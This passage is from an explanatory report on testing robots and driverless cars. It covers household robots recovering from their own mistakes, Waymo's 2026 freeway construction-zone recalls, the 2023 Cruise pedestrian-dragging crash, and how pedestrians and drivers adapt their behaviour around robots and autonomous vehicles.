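The success rates depend on the safety rule Pasch and colleagues chose. It treats a box as a circle that reaches to its corners, so a robot that passes the flat side of an 80-centimetre box with 20 centimetres to spare counts as failing. That margin may be sensible, but a different rule would give a figure other than 61 per cent. The rates also leave out runs in which the software failed at startup. There seem to have been many of these, since 5,480 configurations at 20 runs each make 109,600 runs, but the three campaigns' results add up to 89,739. Pasch and colleagues note that they tested a single robot, only in simulation and in surroundings that barely changed. They plan to add methods that cover pairs of factors without running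 every combination.

### Situations that the robot makes for itself

A household robot also changes the room it is working in. Suppose a test plan lists 20 positions for an upright cup. The robot reaches for the cup, closes its gripper two centimetres short and knocks the cup onto its side behind the kettle. It now has to deal with a situation that the test plan doesn't cover. An open-loop test, which runs the software on a recording of a person doing the task, would not include this situation either, because the person's grasp succeeds.

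What happens after a missed grasp can matter more than the miss itself. A robot that has to put four dishes in the sink might grasp each one at the first attempt 80 per cent of the time. If it can never recover from a miss, it clears all four in 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of trials. If it gets a second try at each dish and picks up toppled dishes as well as upright ones, it clears all four in 85 per cent of trials. If it picks up only 30 per cent of the toppled ones, it clears all four in 55 per cent. A tester who measured only first grasps from the listed positions would record 80 per cent in all three cases.

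Black and colleagues saw milder versions of this. Sometimes the robot's arm hid the spill the robot was supposed to wipe, and sometimes the robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The correct outcome can also depend on what the robot did earlier. In one task in *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), the robot may put sugar in either of two cups, and the test checks whether it later picks the same cup.

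Testers usually undo the robot's changes between trials. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that runs physical trials with little human help and uses a second policy to return the scene to a normal starting state. This keeps the trials comparable, but it means that every trial starts from a tidy scene. Mao and colleagues test systems on five tasks that begin after something has gone wrong, such as a missed grasp or an object that the robot has knocked over. No system scored above 44.2 out of 100 on these tasks.

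The five prepared failures cover only situations that someone thought of in advance. The longer tasks in RobotAgentBench also test robots in situations that their own actions create, which differ from one policy to the next. The simulator does not reset the room between steps, and a robot can lose points for disturbing something it put away earlier. But a toppled cup stays where it fell, so once a tester has seen the situation, anyone can set it up again and run the next version of the policy from there.

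## Temporary obstacles: Waymo's robotaxis in closed freeway lanes, 2026

A road crew may close a freeway lane for only one night, so a driverless car with an excellent map of the road can still be wrong about which lanes it may use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had this problem repeatedly in 2026, and its cars kept entering closed lanes after it had changed their software to prevent it.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

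Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo reported that a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April and that five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize closures and respond to them.

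On 18 May seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. On a 65-mph freeway, US federal guidance allows the cones alongside a closed lane to stand up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart, about eight car lengths, which leaves plenty of room for a car to pass between them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

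The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, taking its taxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. For a robotaxi company, a recall mostly means a software update to cars that it owns. The filing lists thirteen entries but also mentions "other events", so thirteen is a minimum.

Twelve of the thirteen incidents happened on two days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the others are likely to misread it too, whereas a second human driver may well get it right. The filing does not identify the closures, so it is unclear whether all seven cars on 18 May entered the same one.

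### How two sensible rules can combine badly

Waymo said its cars entered the construction zones because the software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. It left the form's space for describing the cause empty. The filing doesn't show how many of the cars recognised the closure and entered anyway.

An invented example shows how the first of these could happen. A car is in the middle lane at 65 miles per hour, a crew has closed the lane to its left, and a truck ahead brakes sharply. One rule in the car's software is to keep clear of hazards, changing lanes if there is room. Another is to stay out of closed lanes. A car that follows either rule alone will usually do the right thing. But the closed lane is probably the emptiest on the freeway because it is closed, so software that looks for the lane with the fewest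 hazards will tend to favour it.

Many planning programs settle such conflicts by giving each option a penalty and choosing the option with the lowest. Waymo has not described its own weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that braking hard behind the truck has a penalty of 10 and entering a closed lane has a penalty of 6. The car enters the lane even when it is certain that the lane is closed. The obvious correction is to raise the penalty for entering to 20. But the software is rarely certain, and a reasonable program multiplies that penalty by its confidence that the lane is closed. At 90 per cent confidence, the penalty for entering is 18 and the car brakes. If spray hides half the cones and confidence is only 40 per cent, the penalty is 8 and the car enters the lane. Raising the penalty therefore helps only when the software recognises the closure with enough confidence.

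With a penalty above 100, the car would stay out of the lane even if it were only 10 per cent sure of a closure. A single cone fallen from a lorry would also make it brake hard in fast traffic when it could have steered safely round the truck. As with ispace's filter, a test plan has to include both real closures and stray cones.

Ordinary testing can find a conflict of this kind. If a team tests hazards only on open freeways and closures only in light traffic, the software will pass both sets of tests, but any plan that covers pairs of factors would include at least one run with a hazard next to a closure. Recognition failures are harder to find this way. "Lane closed" may be one value on the team's list, but it stands for every arrangement of cones, barrels, signs and parked trucks, by day and night, including closures that the crew has only half set up.

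### The June update and the entries that followed

Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June. According to an amended version of the filing, dated 2 July, the update improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to help keep cars out of planned construction zones, and gave its remote assistance staff, whose advice a car can request when its software is uncertain, more ability to help a car that had entered one.

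According to the filing, Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July, with Phoenix first. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove on them without paying passengers for the first month.

Waymo's robotaxis began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on Waymo's next recall filing. The eight presumably include the best-known case, on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. That date comes from Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted by the Associated Press in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo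 autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The police were doing this so that debris could be cleared from the road ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly used the shoulder. According to the California Highway Patrol, as reported by Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block the robotaxi with their cars before it stayed back with the other traffic.

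On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running cars without a human driver on any California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Rules the DMV adopted in April let it restrict one kind of driving without stopping the rest of the service. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The company replied that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it points to a record of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

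### What the update had been tested on

Waymo's amended filing describes what the update changed but not how the company tested it. It doesn't give a pass rate or the number of real or simulated closures tested. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo attributes the November incidents to unusual circumstances, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The explanations below for why the fix did not carry over are therefore inferences.

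According to the filing, the update improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A traffic break on an open freeway has no cones, signs or work crew, so if the software matches this wording, nothing on Interstate 280 would have triggered the improved response. The engineers would have fixed the response to police cars in a construction zone, the situation they had met in May, but not to police cars elsewhere on the freeway.

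Remote assistance has a similar gap. It helps when the car's software is uncertain or staff notice a problem, but classifying a closed lane as open does not in itself trigger a request for help.

Waymo very likely reran its new software on recordings or reconstructions of the spring incidents, since any competent team would start there. Passing that test would show that the software now handles those thirteen entries, but it would show less about the next closure, which may have different cones in different light. Waymo had already made changes in April after cars missed signs on ramps in Phoenix, but a month later cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes from the next lane, between the cones. The trouble came from treating closures as one class, which is the uniformity hypothesis again. The makers of the hypothetical courier robot made a different mistake, forgetting snow altogether.

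The fleet and its surroundings also changed after June. Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September. The June recall covered only cars with the company's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth generation. The sixth generation had only just entered service in June, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Any of these changes could have mattered, but no public account gives the generation of the cars that entered the closed lanes in the autumn.

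The update may also have worked well, but the fleet passed so many closures that the remaining failures still appeared. Suppose that cars running the new software enter one closure in a thousand. A test on 200 closures would then have an 82 per cent chance of showing no entries. A fleet that passed 300 closures a night would enter about twelve in 40 days, and Waymo's cars had eleven recorded incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. The thousand and the 300 are invented, since Waymo has not published how many closures its cars pass. Outsiders therefore cannot check the company's description of the episodes, reported by Potter, as "largely isolated incidents".

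But the calculation treats each entry as an independent accident, and at least six of the eleven came in two groups of three. That looks more like the results of Pasch and colleagues' safety campaign, in which most failures came from configurations that failed every time. If a few closures are arranged so that nearly any Waymo would enter them, sending more cars past the closures they already handle will not reveal the problem.

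### Floods, school buses and hand signals

Waymo's other recalls from the same twelve months involved similar conflicts. In the flood recall of May 2026, a car on a faster road could "slow but not stop" even after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross, as Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, so a rule against stopping there competed with the rule against driving into deep water. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed the cars' maps as interim measures. About a month later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist.

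Waymo issued the school-bus recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a bus moved off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles. That suggests the aim of getting out of the bus's way conflicted with the need to stay stopped for the children. Waymo had already updated the cars when it filed the recall report. According to the Reuters report, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

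The hand-signal recall arose from a crash on 8 May 2026, described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An officer directing traffic at an intersection signaled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The right action depended on an instruction the car could no longer see. A simulation that starts with the officer already hidden would miss the fault, because moving into an apparently clear intersection is normally correct. To catch it, the test has to start while the officer is still visible and then let traffic block the view.

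| Recall | Vehicles | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | About 3,000 | Updated the software before filing |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limited driving in bad weather and changed maps while it worked on a remedy |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Updated the software by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped freeway rides while it worked on a remedy |
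| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Finished updating the software on 6 November |

News reports often present each of these figures as if it were the size of Waymo's fleet, and the two middle ones are easy to confuse. The June figure counts only fifth-generation cars that can drive on freeways without a driver. The November figure covers both generations and appears to be the whole driverless fleet.

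### What would justify reopening the freeways

Waymo filed the two November recalls on the 19th and still had no remedy for the closed lanes at the end of the month. CBS News reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. That condition doesn't specify how many closures, or what kinds, the evidence must cover. A useful demonstration would include closures that the engineers had not seen while writing the fix, set up by people who did not work on it. Waymo can gather more examples because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

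Waymo can also reduce how much the cars have to recognise for themselves. A road authority knows about planned works days ahead and can pass on the times and places, although crews start late, finish early and sometimes close a different lane. For emergencies, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state's new rules provide for zones that driverless vehicles may not enter and must leave if already inside. These zones suit a fixed site, such as a burning building, better than a traffic break, which moves along the freeway with the police cars and may be over in minutes.

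The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no communication with Waymo about the incident on Interstate 280. The robotaxi had only its sensors to rely on, and the scene kept changing because officers moved their cars to block it each time it tried to get past. A simulation that only replayed the police cars' recorded movements would have become inaccurate as soon as the new software drove differently from the robotaxi.

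## A person where no test had put one: the Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco made its worst decision within a twentieth of a second of stopping with an injured woman underneath it. Nobody had time to intervene, unlike on Interstate 280, where the police could move their cars until the Waymo stayed back.

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the crash and the company's dealings with regulators, and it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024) merges the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both show the company in the best possible light.

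### From the green light to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

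| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She comes off the Nissan, which has carried her on its hood and roof |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the robotaxi about 6.5 metres from the point of contact |
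| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It sets off again, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

### Two predictions that the software never compared

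For most of this time the robotaxi's sensors worked well. One of its lidars (laser scanners) detected the woman 38 seconds before the collision, and the software correctly classified her as a pedestrian until shortly after the Nissan hit her. The software also correctly predicted that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane in time, so the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while she was still crossing in front of it. Koopman points out that California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

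By 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. The software checked both paths for conflicts with the robotaxi's own and found none. According to Exponent, it did not consider that the woman and the Nissan might hit each other, so nothing prompted it to prepare for what might follow. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later.

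Her path from then on depended on the Nissan, which swerved left across the centre line and then right again. Nobody could have predicted where she would land, but the robotaxi did not need a prediction to brake. A driver who sees a car hit someone in the next lane can brake because the person could end up anywhere. Koopman similarly concludes that a collision with a pedestrian in an adjacent lane is a serious risk because its outcome is so unpredictable.

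Instead, the robotaxi kept its speed and then gently accelerated. Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the software was tracking her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. It braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact and about half a second earlier than it did.

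A person could not have reacted that fast, because drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. At 18.4 mph, a car covers 9 to 13 metres in that time. Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is therefore well supported. Exponent also concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation. Reacting then would have given the robotaxi 2.9 seconds before contact, and it needed only 0.78 seconds.

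### The wrong kind of collision

After a collision, one part of Cruise's software decided whether the car would stay put or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the decision depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it and how severe the impact seemed.

To work out which part of the car had hit the object, the software used the object's tracked position just before the impact. By then the car was blocking its lidars' view of most of the woman, and they detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

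The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no lane farther out to move into. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software also wrongly determined that the car had to move. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had been right about either its lane or the need to move.

The failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because the software treated anything it hit that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a person who might be hurt. Better pedestrian recognition would not have prevented the dragging unless it also gave her correct position.

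A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body was holding the car back, and one wheel spun. A check on the car's own condition found the mismatch between the wheel speeds and put the software into a mode meant for malfunctions, which stopped the car. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel, writes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

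Pulling over is right after most crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and others may run into it. Cruise had also been heavily criticized for robotaxis that got stuck and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But pulling over is safe only if the car has located everyone it might have hit. Exponent says that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

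Cruise's remote assistance staff could have checked the scene, but although they connected within about five seconds, the car was already moving. According to an interviewer's notes, one of them had seen the woman flung onto the hood and heard the bumps. Koopman argues in a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging. The car would instead have blocked a lane for a little longer.

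### Why a list of scenarios rarely gets this far

There is little reason to keep running a collision-avoidance test after the car has hit or missed the obstacle, because the result is already known. In the Cruise crash, the software made its most harmful decision almost two seconds after such a test would have recorded a failure.

Testers who simply let their simulations run would wait a long time for a similar crash. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the other driver hits the pedestrian in one run in 100, that one in ten of those impacts throws her into the tested car's lane, that the car then hits her half the time, and that she ends up underneath it in one in five of those cases. Only one run in 10,000 would then be useful, even without requiring the raised leg and the mislabelled map.

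Some Cruise staff thought it impractical to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and Koopman quotes them calling the case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unlikely, but a person could end up lying under or against a stopped robotaxi in many other ways. A cyclist might skid into it, or someone might trip while crossing in front of it. Koopman suggests that the woman, had she seen the Nissan coming, might have run back into the robotaxi's path. A list of scenarios needs a separate entry for each of these, and most teams would think of only a few. A list of situations could instead have one entry, "person on the ground touching the car", regardless of how the person got there.

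Testers can also start from that situation. Mao and colleagues did this with household robots by beginning some tasks with an object already knocked over. For a car, the simplest version is to lay a dummy under the front bumper, tell the car to drive off and see whether it moves.

That test would be worth running, but it might not have reproduced the Cruise fault. The software was wrong about both the position of the impact and the edge of the lane, and the crash depended on both errors. A car that starts the test parked has no record of a recent impact, so it can't have misjudged which side the impact was on. To recreate the crash, testers would have to put the dummy under the car and also supply the software with both errors. A test's starting state therefore has to include what the software has stored about its surroundings, as well as the surroundings themselves.

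Driving records contain few examples of collisions with pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation of Cruise, the company identified 2,759 reports that concerned either avoiding pedestrians or behaviour after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and only five involved a collision with one. A team could learn a good deal about near misses from these reports, but very little about how a car should behave when someone is on the ground beside it.

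### The recall and the end of the service

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the cars might be unable to respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian, and Cruise had not told the department about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, over internet connections that kept failing, and had not pointed out the dragging in words. Koopman thinks that this, arguably more than the crash, eventually forced Cruise to shut down its operations.

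Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software in 950 cars on 2 November. It had spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, which it said took that long partly because the circumstances were so rare. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent. Cruise may have been unlucky, or it may have underestimated how common the fault was, and one crash is not enough to tell which.

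Cruise reported that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. That check is necessary, but like a rerun of Waymo's spring lane closures, it covers a case the engineers already knew about. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and never restarted its robotaxi service. GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, and by the time NHTSA closed its investigation the following month, Cruise's driving software was no longer running on public roads.

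A related fault later turned up at another company, Zoox. On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider. The cause, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), was that at less than half a metre per second the car could fail to detect a person lying at certain places immediately next to it. Zoox paused its driverless cars, wrote an update within a week and tested it in simulation and on real vehicles before resuming service. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

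Zoox's filing also describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. This is a useful safeguard because it runs in parallel with the software that tracks people, but Zoox does not say that it holds the car still until staff reply. Neither company's filing describes a general set of tests for behaviour after a collision, so there is little public evidence that testing has changed much beyond fixing the faults these incidents exposed. Regulators, however, have started to ask about this testing.

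### A child between stopped cars

The next well-known collision with a pedestrian was much closer to what testers plan for. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the street through a queue of stopped vehicles. A Waymo with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the side of the street with minor injuries.

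A child running out from behind a vehicle is a standard test case for automatic braking, and it is easy to vary. Testers can change the child's speed, the car's speed and the gap between the vehicles, then measure the speed at impact. Victor (2021) lists collision avoidance as a category in Waymo's safety evaluation and describes the human driver used for comparison as unimpaired, with eyes always on the conflict.

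Waymo made such a comparison after the crash in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so the difference matters a great deal if the model is right.

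The comparison takes the 17 mph as given, though. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 15 mph would stop in less distance than one travelling at 17 mph needs to slow to 6 mph, assuming both brake at the same point and equally hard. A test that always starts with the car at 17 mph can measure how well it brakes, but not whether it should have been going slower.

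NHTSA is also investigating what the car did after the impact. It stopped in its lane almost at once and stayed there while a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services. The agent later directed the car to the side of the road. Koopman recommended this order after the Cruise crash, but the girl had got up and walked away, so the car did not have to work out whether anyone was underneath it.

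## People who change their behaviour because of the robot

People who share a place with a robot for weeks or months learn how it behaves, and some of them change their own behaviour in response. Testing how a robot will cope with pedestrians who have already met it many times is much harder than testing how it copes with one who steps back when it approaches. Nothing suggests that the people in the Cruise and Waymo collisions acted as they did because the cars were driverless.

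### Children in a shopping mall

Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, studied a humanoid service robot that patrolled a shopping mall in Osaka. When somebody stood in its way, the robot asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it turned and went the other way. Some children, mostly in groups with no parent close by, repeatedly blocked it on purpose and called it names, and a few kicked or punched it.

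The researchers built a statistical model of when children abused the robot. It used how long people had been with the robot, how many others were around, and the heights of the people nearby, with 1.4 metres separating children from adults. The risk grew the longer children stayed with the robot in a place with few adults. The researchers then combined the model with a pedestrian simulator so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. When the predicted risk was high, the robot headed for taller people or a busier part of the mall. In the real mall, children abused the robot less often when it used this rule.

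The return to the mall mattered because the model described children who had met a robot that asked politely and turned back, not one that hurried off towards the nearest adult. The simulated children could not learn that the robot now did this. *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, a companion study, interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. Such a child might find a robot that runs away more fun than one that stands still. The field trial could show how children first reacted to the new rule, but a child who came every weekend might work out how to herd the robot into a corner.

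A delivery robot that always stops for people could run into the same trouble more slowly. Suppose that before launch its makers test it among 1,000 passers-by who have never seen one, and two of them block it to see what happens. The robot stops, as it should, and passes the test. Those two people now know that it always stops, and so does anyone who watched them or saw the video. A year later half the people on its route know, and one in ten of those blocks it, for fun or to get past first. Among 1,000 passers-by there are now 50 blockers who know and one who is just curious. The robot meets 51 blockers where the test had two, although nobody has changed its software. (All these figures are invented.)

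A list of situations to test would not reveal the problem. "Person steps in front of the robot" was on the list from the start, and the robot handles it correctly every time. But people now step in front of it 25 times as often, and those who know that it will wait may stand there for longer. A robot that could finish its round with two stops may not finish with 51. Its makers might respond by making it stop less readily, and people would then have to learn its new behaviour.

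People also adapt in ways that help robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of video from stations and other transit spaces, points to a recurring finding that robots presented as fully autonomous depend on passers-by to clear a path for them and adjust to their movements. A robot's good record in a trial may therefore partly reflect the patience of the people around it, and people could become less patient once the robots are common.

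### The pedestrian and the car that always stops

Crossing a road in front of a car is like a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study what changes when the car is driverless. As an illustration with invented payoffs, each side gets 1 for saving a few seconds, −1 for losing them, and −1,000 for a collision.

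| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian +1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

The car does better by stopping if the pedestrian is sure to cross, and the pedestrian does better by waiting if the car is sure to keep going. Either outcome is stable, so what happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

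A pedestrian facing a human driver has to allow for the driver being drunk, distracted or unwilling to brake. If the chance that the car fails to stop is r, crossing is worth (1 − r) × 1 − r × 1,000 on average, which is better than waiting only when r is below about one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, crossing is worth about −9, so the pedestrian waits. If the car always stops, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies and crossing is always worth +1, so the pedestrian never has a reason to wait.

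Millard-Ball's model therefore predicts that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity", as a UC Santa Cruz news release put it, and that driverless cars will be slow in cities as a result. This depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out, and on the cars actually stopping.

In cities where self-driving cars operate, people can now easily recognise them by their conspicuous sensors, but it is less clear whether the cars always stop. According to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that did not stop while he was crossing a street in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Pedestrians can therefore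 learn to make such a car stop by looking determined to cross.

Waymo's cars have changed their behaviour too. In an interview broadcast by WHRO (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley described the early ones as deferential, and the company now wants them to be "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the change was needed to run a larger service in San Francisco, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

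The game shows why such a change could be risky for a while. Suppose a pedestrian has learned from years of deferential cars that only one in 10,000 fails to stop. Crossing then seems worth about +0.9. If the new software fails to stop one time in a hundred for someone who steps out that late, crossing is actually worth −9, but the pedestrian will go on crossing until they learn of the change from experience or the news. Nobody has reported that this happened when Waymo changed its software, and the published examples of assertiveness are mostly about lane changes and getting round obstructions. But a test with pedestrians who expect an ordinary car would not reveal this risk.

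### What drivers do around driverless cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps human drivers leave when they change lanes just ahead of a Waymo car with the gaps they leave just ahead of nearby human-driven cars. It measures the gap at the moment of every such lane change in 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo cars.

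| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers cutting in left about two metres less space in front of Waymos than in front of other vehicles, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). The difference is modest. Based on the study's test statistic, a randomly chosen cut-in in front of a Waymo would have a shorter gap than one in front of another vehicle about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Gaps under five metres were less common in front of Waymos.

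The higher speed of the cars cutting in front of Waymos is doubtful evidence that drivers expect Waymos to give way, though Alhuraish and colleagues interpret it that way. A car that is already ahead and moving faster is pulling away. In 645 of the 706 cases, the gap was not closing at the moment of the cut-in, so a shorter gap is less dangerous than it sounds.

The researchers acknowledge a bigger problem with blaming the drivers. A Waymo keeps more space in front of it than most people do, which may invite merges that nobody would attempt ahead of a human driver following closely. Some of the two metres may therefore come from how the Waymo drives rather than from what people think of it.

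In studies of drivers following automated cars, it is also hard to tell whether people are responding to the car's label or to its driving. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, varied the look and driving style of the car in front separately in a driving simulator, so that the two responses could be distinguished. In recordings from Lyft's automated cars, people followed the automated cars more closely than they followed human drivers. *Beyond behavioural change* (2024) found that this was partly due to factors other than a change in people's behaviour. It emphasises the cars' steady driving, since people can follow a car more closely if it never brakes sharply, whether or not they know it is automated.

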